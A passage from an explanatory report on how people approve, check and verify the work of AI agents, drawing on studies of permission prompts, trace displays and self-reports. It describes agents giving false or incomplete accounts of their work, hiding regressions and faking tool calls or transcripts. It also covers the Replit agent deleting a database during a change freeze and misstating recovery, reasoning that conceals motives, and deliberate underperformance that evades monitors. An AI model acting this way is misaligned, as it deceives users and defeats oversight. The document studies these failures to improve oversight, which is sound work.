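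Users often respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. But people look harder at larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they also arrive less often and describe what the agent is trying to achieve.

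### What software practitioners refuse

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought the prompts defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

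These are self-reports, and people may overestimate how carefully they read, but the survey also shows what they would like to be careful about. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other permissions. Most said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). The requests they said they would never grant include access to sensitive data (61.7%) and administrator-level control of the computer (56.1%).

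The interviews suggest that a yes or no often fails to express what the user means. After one participant refused several requests while debugging, the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way, and the participant couldn't tell whether it was respecting the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach, and showing whether an action can be undone. They also warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since the user may just be tired.

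### What students wanted to approve

People who are new to agents also want to approve some actions much more than others. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

| Task | Wish for approval | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 2.85 | 3.90 |
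| Write and send an email to a professor | 4.65 | 3.10 |
| Compare internship offers | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 2.40 | 3.80 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without a confirmation step, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send it and still expected a chance to review it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which people accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their approval.

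The researchers had classed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, yet it was the one students least wanted to approve. The researchers suggest that people care most about actions that are irreversible and visible to others. But in the assignment check, the agent only recommended a file and left the student to submit it, whereas it sent the email itself. That difference could explain much of the result. The students also all did the tasks in the same order, and the version of OpenClaw they used sent emails without a preview. The study is good evidence that people want to see an email before it goes out, but it can't separate the possible reasons.

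The students also cared about small side effects. In the scheduling task, eight of them were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them. Few people would want to approve such a file in advance, but a line in the summary would have told the students about it.

### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

Designers can use these preferences to decide which actions an agent should ask about. In *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading*, the design firm AI Guild Blue (2026) sorts actions by their stakes and whether the user can undo them. Applied to the desktop, its rule might look like this.

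| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Move a screenshot: go ahead and offer an undo button | Delete an empty file: follow a standing rule |
| High stakes | Merge the backup folders: go ahead and list it in a digest for later review | Email a contract to a client: ask first |

The agent stops to ask the user in only one of the four boxes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) considers five factors: reversibility, effects on other people and systems, the agent's confidence, cost, and whether the action is new in that context. It would require approval for every deletion, email and purchase. This is safer if people read the prompts, but someone whose agent buys groceries every day would soon stop reading them. AI Guild Blue's approach could replace most of those prompts with a spending limit.

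The simpler scheme also has a weakness, because actions can become harder to reverse over time. If the agent has recorded where each file came from, the owner can easily reverse a merge of her backup folders tonight, but it may be much harder after she has edited files in both places for a week. A digest therefore has to reach her while she can still undo the actions it lists.

Someone also has to set the rules for when an agent asks permission. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They found that the commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users could neither inspect nor control. Finer settings could offer something in between, but Pochampally and colleagues warn that with too many settings, people may make choices that are far too loose or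 too strict.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested very simple permission rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance. The rules covered only spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, and participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. All three groups then supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

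The group with rules blocked the fewest of those seven, at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of each action and 14.5 points lower than with the automated reviewer. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them.

Complexity can't be the whole problem, because four settings are not complicated. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the agent was working. They then approved many of the actions they should have refused. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

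Judging by Yan's figures, people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts and should have refused more than a third of them. Prompts are probably more effective when there are few of them and the answer is often no.

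Designers can make more actions reversible, which reduces prompts without requiring users to write rules. They could block permanent deletion and have the desktop agent move unwanted items to a holding folder for 30 days. The agent would then not need approval to remove the empty files and folders, and the owner could focus on the email with the contract.

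## Can people find an agent's mistakes when they come back?

If the agent never asked about the scanned letters, the owner's last chance to catch the mistake is when she checks the finished work. By then she has a tidy desktop, a summary and a long trace, and she has no particular reason to think anything is wrong.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that can operate a web browser, run code and handle files. Its trace contains the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

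### The price of aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to divide their attention. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser or try again. The table excludes attempts that hit a technical fault or ran out of time.

| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The participant added two side dishes; the log listed three items, but the cart held two |
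| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Work out what annual aquarium passes would save | 10 of 12 | The agent most often guessed the price of a child's ticket |

The aquarium task concerned a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, who would visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The sum is simple:

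saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − price of the annual passes

But the daily price depends on several details missing from the request. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. If its estimate for the five-year-old was $5 too high, the saving would be $20 too high. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the correct answer.

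The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed, one would have used the average price, another the highest, and another only weekend prices. Finally, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants found out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

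Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had specified something else, so they could have marked an answer for a Seattle family as correct even if it used prices for visitors from other states.

These errors are easy to miss. The answer is a single dollar figure, which looks equally plausible whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it. The residency assumption is even harder to notice, because the agent made it by leaving a box on the website unticked, and a list of actions doesn't normally include the ones an agent didn't take. On the Seattle Children's Museum website, which puts all its prices on one page, the same agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington, so its assumption seems to have depended on the website's layout.

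Many participants focused on the final result, and some opened the trace only if the result looked odd. Checking this way would catch a negative saving but not one that was off by $20. Others had doubts but didn't pursue them. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Most also found the trace wordy and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else.

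### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary to go beside the full trace. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements that a right answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and separately listed the assumptions the agent had made.

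Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished runs as though they had just returned to them. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right answer.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 294 seconds |
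| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 542 seconds |

The specification did best, but each display had its own three questions, so its questions may have been easier to check. One flowchart question asked for the version of the dog genome that was current in May 2020, while a specification question asked for gyms near the Mothman Museum in West Virginia. Participants could also answer "insufficient information", which counted as correct for both wrong answers in the citation display but for only one wrong answer in each of the other displays. People also spent longest with the specification, partly because they went back to the full trace more often, so the extra reading may have helped them as much as the lists did.

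Participants' preferences are also inconclusive. On average they liked the specification best and the full Magentic-UI trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace came first. They seem to have valued access to all the detail, even though they didn't enjoy reading it.

### Why a sensible process is so convincing

Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the scores. Six people said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent had approached the task reasonably. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. Another believed the result because the steps seemed logical.

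Looking at the process is a reasonable way to check an agent's work. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent, which was supposed to find hikes recommended by people with children, had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A list of steps can reveal that one is missing, but it is much less useful when the agent took all the right steps and did one of them badly.

How much the owner should learn from a sensible process depends on how often she would see one when the answer is wrong. Suppose 70% of an agent's answers are right, and its steps look sensible in 95% of the right runs and 85% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented, but they show the problem. After seeing sensible steps, the probability that the answer is right is:

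(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) = 72%

Reading the whole list should make her only two percentage points more confident. If she then learns that the agent guessed a price, which happens in 5% of right runs and 50% of wrong ones, the same calculation lowers her confidence from 70% to 19%, a far larger change than the rest of the list produces.

For the aquarium task, a summary of steps and a list of requirements and assumptions might compare like this.

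| What affects the answer | Summary of steps | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Who is going | Read the request | Met: two adults, children aged five and two |
| Price of a child's ticket | Collected daily ticket prices | Not found: used an estimate |
| Where the family lives | Opened the ticket page | Assumed: outside Washington State |
| Days of the visits | Selected a date | Assumed: all four visits cost the same |
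| Number of visits | Multiplied by four and subtracted the passes | Met: four visits |

Everything in the middle column is accurate, but nearly all of it would be the same if the agent had found the correct youth price. The right-hand column has the three entries that could change the answer. Pu and colleagues use decision cards for a similar purpose while the agent is still working.

Participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. But some felt lost without the order of events, and one said the specification left the context "very torn apart". The evidence also misled one participant, who accepted a wrong answer because the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". The answer could still fail on criteria she hadn't considered.

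### Faster checks and more confident mistakes

In the third study, the researchers combined the most useful parts of the earlier displays. They kept the full trace and added requirements and assumptions that linked to the matching text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unclear, or a red cross if the result contradicted it.

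Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser to check it.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
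| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is an effect size like the Cohen's d in the car experiment, with a correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. For two separate groups of answers, the formula is:

g = (difference in means ÷ pooled standard deviation) × [1 − 3 ÷ (4 × degrees of freedom − 1)]

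People caught errors an average of 41.2 seconds faster with the new display. The pooled standard deviation of these times was 61.7 seconds, with 24 degrees of freedom (26 answers minus two), so the difference is −0.67 standard deviations, or −0.65 after the correction. The comparison of overall accuracy uses a paired version of the formula because everyone tried both displays.

Based on the averages in the results, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and 13 of 24 with the new display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the ordinary trace. So the new display helped people find errors sooner but didn't help them find more.

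The study had only 12 participants, so it is weak evidence about the size of any effect. When 12 people try both conditions, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, at least about 0.9 standard deviations of the individual differences between conditions. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. The interval for speed includes no effect, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. The confidence result also depends on 11 missed errors with each display, some of them from the same people, and the errors missed with one display may have been harder than those missed with the other. The study shows that users can overlook a guessed ticket price, but it is far too small to establish how often they do.

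Still, one plausible reason for the extra confidence is that the researchers filled in the new display by hand from the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Traces do sometimes misstate what happened, as the pizza order shows. One participant complained that the ticks made the system look "100% confident". Another accepted an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, so a list of requirements can also persuade users by making the process look sensible.

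Nine of the 12 people also checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and some then missed an error elsewhere. Omissions were especially hard to spot. One question asked which of Apple's directors had not held top executive posts at their companies when they joined the board. The agent named Susan Wagner but missed two others, and a user could confirm that Wagner belonged on the list without learning that it was incomplete.

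The only closely comparable experiment is also small. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) studied 96 web-agent runs and found that only about a quarter of the steps were relevant to the answer. They built a tool that picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters in place. A user can see, for instance, that the agent looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and correct the search on the spot.

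Fourteen people used the tool for four tasks and an ordinary display with source links for another four. They took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with the tool and 168 without it. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with the tool and 4.82 without it. But when the agent was wrong, they submitted a correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some people checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right.

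In both experiments, better navigation saved time and raised confidence more clearly than it improved accuracy. The time saved helps users, particularly those who would otherwise have to redo the task, but they may also stop looking for mistakes sooner. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed reasoning by AI models, people who missed an error trusted the model nearly as much as they did when its reasoning was flawless, which suggests how false confidence could last.

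### Does reading the full reasoning help?

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving people everything is safer than using short displays that leave things out. In the study, 559 people used a chat assistant while answering ten logic questions of the kind used for admission to American law schools. The assistant got only five right on its own, so anyone who copied its answers would score five.

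One group saw the assistant's answer alone. A second saw a summary of its reasoning followed by the answer. A third saw the full reasoning and then had to press a button to reveal the answer.

| Average | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the assistant, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

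The people who saw the most reasoning did worst, but they thought they had done as well as everyone else. About 35% of them treated the assistant as their main source of answers. Another 10% found the reasoning a burden, and one called it "so incredibly long".

But the length of the reasoning may not be the cause. GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available, so while the other two groups used GPT-5, the third used a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. The researchers chose questions on which the two models had the same score, but one model's explanations could still have been more confusing or more persuasive than the other's. The button was another difference. The fairer comparison is between the answer alone and the summary, since both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust and left the scores about the same.

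None of the displays made people good judges of their own work. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants were only 4.7 to 6.5 points more confident about the questions they got right than about those they got wrong. Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking people for their own reasoning before showing them the model's. About a fifth of the full-reasoning group already worked this way, comparing the assistant's argument with one of their own. But the researchers had added the button to encourage that habit, and the group with the button still scored lowest.

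These participants had each question in front of them and had not delegated a long task and left, so the result applies to agents only by analogy. Unlike them, the owner of the desktop already knows where some of her files belong. She could pick five important documents and look for each one before reading the agent's summary, so that the summary doesn't influence her check. She would still learn little about the other 184 files.

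### What better models would change

The agents in these experiments are now old. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o in their second study and GPT-5 in their third. The runs in the HANSEL experiment came from models that completed only about 40% of their tasks. A current agent would probably scroll down to the appetizers and find the youth price, so the failure rate of 10 in 12 is weak evidence of what users should expect now.

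The findings about people depend less on which model was used. Participants in the second and third studies all judged finished runs that the researchers had chosen in advance, so the agent's overall failure rate didn't affect whether they could spot a particular wrong answer. If a newer model made the same error and gave an equally orderly account of it, people would probably miss the mistake just as often. A better model would make traces less tiring to read only if it also wrote shorter ones.

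Better models could make checking harder, since people stop watching things that usually work. Half the answers in the third study were wrong, and the participants were looking for errors, so a user at home might catch fewer than 13 in 24 errors.

People's standards also change as they see results. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". Several added dishes to their pizza order once they had seen the menu. If users only work out what they want by looking at the results, they will still need to review the work of a more capable agent.

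Residency is a similar problem. An agent that reads the aquarium's website perfectly still won't find out where the family lives.

### Showing the choices the agent did not make

A second study led by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin, this time at the University of Washington, also uses an aquarium example. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical teacher who asks an agent for the price of tickets for 50 children and six adults. She compares the answer with the website, confirms that it fits her budget and has the agent buy the tickets. At the aquarium, she has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

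The researchers call the agent's price "task-valid" because it fit the request as she worded it, but not "user-valid", because it didn't fit her circumstances. She could have verified every step without finding a mistake or learning that there was another price, which she needed to know.

After the run, a path map shows the user which other choices the agent could have made and what each would have produced. For the aquarium, it might give one total for residents and another for visitors. The user can then pick the total that applies to her, so the agent doesn't have to interrupt her during the run.

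The researchers tested the idea on data analysis, where reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions. One of their two questions was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Each question had nine defensible analyses based on experts' choices, and the results ranged from negative to positive. The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the results. Everyone saw a single analysis for one question and either three or nine for the other. The single analysis was always one of the two most extreme.

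To measure over-reliance, the researchers used the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first belief towards the displayed result:

weight of advice = (final belief − first belief) ÷ (displayed result − first belief)

Someone who moves from 0 to 6 after seeing a result of 10 has given that result a weight of 0.6. Participants who saw several analyses gave extreme results about 0.28 less weight (interval 0.15 to 0.41). They also spent 138 seconds longer on the results and found them more demanding. Nine analyses had only a little more effect than three, so a short selection may be enough.

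Part of this effect is unsurprising, because a person who sees a low, a middle and a high result has less reason to move towards either end than one who sees only the high result. The experiment also had no wrong answers to catch, so it can't show that path maps help people find errors. The researchers also asked participants what they would try next, and the answers are more informative. Only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis, such as a different statistical model. One wanted to try other approaches but couldn't think of any.

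That is a problem for an ordinary list of assumptions. "Assumed: outside Washington State" helps the teacher only if she realizes that residents pay a different price. She would see this if the agent showed her the two totals side by side. On the desktop, an owner who reads "40 files with 'scan' in the name are photographs" has to imagine the alternative, while a map could show that the same files would go to Documents if the agent sorted them by content.

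The researchers took their alternatives from experts, though. An agent would have to think of its own and might miss some. Exploring more paths also takes more computing, which the study did not measure. And some paths exclude each other. An agent can look up the prices for residents and visitors, but it can't buy both sets of tickets to see which the aquarium accepts, so the teacher would have to see her map before the purchase.

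## Can an agent's report of its own work be relied on?

Summaries, traces and path maps depend on the agent's accuracy if the agent supplies the facts in them. Most status displays rely on self-report, the agent's own account of its progress or results, sometimes condensed by a second model. The alternative is observed state, which the surrounding software records independently of that account. For example, the desktop agent's message "I moved 53 photos" is a self-report, while a listing of the Photos folder is observed state.

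### Four ways a report can mislead

An agent's report can misdescribe what it did. When Manus planned a trip for Zhou and colleagues, its log listed 4 July but the screen showed 9 July. Such mismatches were the most common agent error they saw. In a pizza order observed by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the log listed three items but the cart held two, and the participant read the log and believed it. An agent will make mistakes like these if it issues a command and then reports the intended effect without looking at the page again.

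An agent can also call a task complete when it isn't. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request it was supposed to update still showed conflicts.

The reason an agent gives for an action may not be what led to it. Suppose an agent moves a user's backup folders into Documents. If she asks why, it might answer that it was avoiding duplicates. That could be the real reason, but she can't confirm it from a list of files.

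A report can also mislead by leaving something out, and the user won't discover the omission by checking whether the report's statements are true. "All 189 items sorted" may be accurate even if the agent also deleted seven other things. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash recorded four regressions, cases where its changes had made results worse, but didn't mention them in its report.

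### What Replit's agent said about recovery

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (The Register, 2025) reports that he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. It reports that a day later he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and had lied about a unit test, which checks one small part of a program.

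The agent then deleted Lemkin's live database during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission and wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." It said it had panicked when its queries came back empty.

The agent also told him that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database because the agent had destroyed every version, but the rollback worked. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback included "any database changes." The passage described the development environment, but Replit did not yet automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

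People tend to believe a confession because it counts against whoever makes it. The agent's confession was right about the deletion but wrong about the recovery, and Lemkin could have lost his data permanently if he had believed it. The published messages don't show whether the agent's claim that it panicked describes what happened inside the model. A language model can produce that explanation simply because people often explain their mistakes that way.

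Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claims about the database. Doing so might have helped, but it would have produced another self-report, whereas trying the rollback settled the question.

### How often agents claim too much

Researchers can easily verify whether an agent opened a file. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used this check in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* to test 12 models on five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. They asked each agent to review all the files and explain how it had scoped its review. The files were short enough for every model to take in all at once, and the researchers did not break any tools or withhold anything the agents needed.

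A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each agent's report with the list of files it had read. The table shows five of the models, with 100 runs each, and the total for all 12.

| Model | Read from every file | Missed files and admitted it | Missed files and didn't mention it | Missed files but claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
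| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| All 12 models (1,140 runs) | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

Agents missed at least one file in about two thirds of the runs, and in 80.4% of those they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the missed files. Grok-4.6 rarely made false claims but usually left out that it had skipped files, while Opus 5 never left this out but made more false claims.

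If a user receives a report from these agents that claims a full review, the claim is more likely to be false than true. The agents made this claim falsely 409 times and read from every file in 366 runs, so false claims would slightly outnumber true ones even if the agents had claimed a full review in all 366.

An agent's admission that its work is incomplete is much better evidence than a claim that it is finished. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion but none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. Bad news can also be wrong, as it was from Replit's agent, but a user who reads "I skipped 12 files" can usually believe it.

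The false claims concealed defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that read from every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed 77%, but their users would know that the remaining files still needed review.

Delegating work to other agents didn't solve the problem. When the researchers required six of the models to use subagents, which the main agent starts and directs, the models covered more files. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A main agent may only be repeating what its subagents told it. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5, a document about the model's testing and safety, that the model can do this without verifying the subagents' claims.

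These rates come from demanding reviews, which the researchers designed mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce false claims. Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 100 runs, but its results on another test were very different. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 puts its rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. A model that summarizes its own code honestly may still make false claims about how much it has read.

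Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to lie.

Tests that check the result of the work also find many false claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where a database's state shows whether the agent succeeded. Agents that explicitly signalled completion claimed success in 75.8% of the tasks they failed. This figure covers only failed tasks, so it isn't the share of success claims that were false.

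Yang and colleagues provide the best estimate for everyday work. They compared 435 randomly selected reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, and the figure counts a report with one bad sentence the same as one that is wrong throughout. The researchers could also have missed some false claims, because they left claims unresolved when the record couldn't settle them.

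*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' accounts of what went wrong with their agents, and 679 of these (10.3%) describe an agent that misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting that it had updated it.

Correcting a false report takes time. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent backed down. Resolving each case took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of agent time, though half took under six minutes. These times exclude users' reading, thinking and typing.

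Training may encourage false claims. If the people or programs that grade a model's work see only its final report, a convincing account of unfinished work can earn as much reward as finished work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its 2025 model o3, and said it reduced them by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues did not test what caused the false claims. Advani found false claims of success more common on easy tasks, because agents stopped after very little exploration, though one might expect more on hard tasks, where doing the work takes more effort than claiming to have done it.

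### Does the stated reasoning give the real reason?

The reasoning that many agents show as they work is not always a full record of why they acted, though a user could easily take it for one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and compared each model's answers with and without the hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

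Those models are now old, but newer ones don't necessarily reveal more in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. These were adversarial tests, so they don't measure how often its reasoning is misleading in ordinary use. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules.

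A model's written reasoning can also differ from what researchers find in its internal activity. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how researchers examined the model's internal activity while it was breaking rules. They regularly found signs of concealment, even when its written reasoning showed none. The notes also report that the model made far fewer misleading claims about its own actions. So a model can report its actions more accurately while its written reasoning remains a poor guide to why it took them.

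Reasoning text can still give the owner useful clues, such as the rule about "scan" files. But if the text never mentions deleting anything, she can't conclude that the agent won't.

### Checking the report against records

For most claims about an agent's actions, designers can take the facts from the tools it used and the systems it changed instead of relying on its own account.

| What the agent reports | A record that could check it | What the record doesn't settle |
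|---|---|---|
| "I sorted 189 items" | File listings from before and after the run | Whether each item is in the right folder |
| "I fixed the error" | The changed lines of code and the test results | Whether the program works in conditions nobody tested |
| "I booked the hotel from 4 July" | The hotel's booking record | Whether those dates suit the traveller |
| "I ordered three items" | The shop's order and the card transaction | Whether the user wanted them |
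| "I emailed the contract" | The mail server's log and the sent message | Whether it was the right version |

The booking record would have shown 9 July, and the shop's cart would have shown two items. Software can make these comparisons automatically and alert the user only when something doesn't match. But the agent's own log may not be enough, because it can record that a command finished without showing what it achieved.

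A genuine record can also support a false claim if it concerns the wrong thing. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy." The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version, and the new one hadn't started. Another agent filtered a code checker's output to keep only the line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean." A third tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, got a result in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung immediately. A status display should therefore show what a test examined, which version it ran on and under what conditions, as well as whether it passed.

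When claims are too varied to check with simple rules, a second model can compare the report with the records. Yang and colleagues built a checker, FaithDetector, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a guide to the false claims they had found in earlier reports. On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, while the same model caught 60% when it was just asked to find them. About 91% of the claims FaithDetector flagged were unfaithful, compared with 79% of those the model flagged with the plain request.

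In one case, FaithDetector correctly flagged a claim that a list had "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button. It also raised a false alarm about a file that a standard installation command creates automatically, because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. The results are promising, but the checker missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. It may also do less well by other people's standards, because the same team developed the guide and decided which claims were unfaithful.

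Users can rely on records of an agent's work only if the agent can't alter them. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the incident contained faked tool calls. Some agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and had tried out ways to tamper with them. A log kept by the website or the operating system would be harder to fake, if the agent doesn't have permission to edit it.

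### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for keeping such records, at a time when agents often failed at simple tasks. They were thinking mainly of regulators, companies and investigators, who would need to know where agents were acting and for whom. They proposed three measures:

- An agent identifier is a label on what an agent produces or requests. A hotel's website might receive one with a booking, and it could link to a card naming the agent's developer, its user and its permissions.
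- Real-time monitoring examines an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks problems, such as a purchase above a spending limit. The company running the monitor does not have to store the activity.
- Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs for later investigation. The company running the agent can keep one, and so can each service that the agent uses.

The separate logs are especially useful for checking self-reports. If Manus's log shows 4 July and the hotel's shows 9 July, an investigator can see that something went wrong between the click and the booking.

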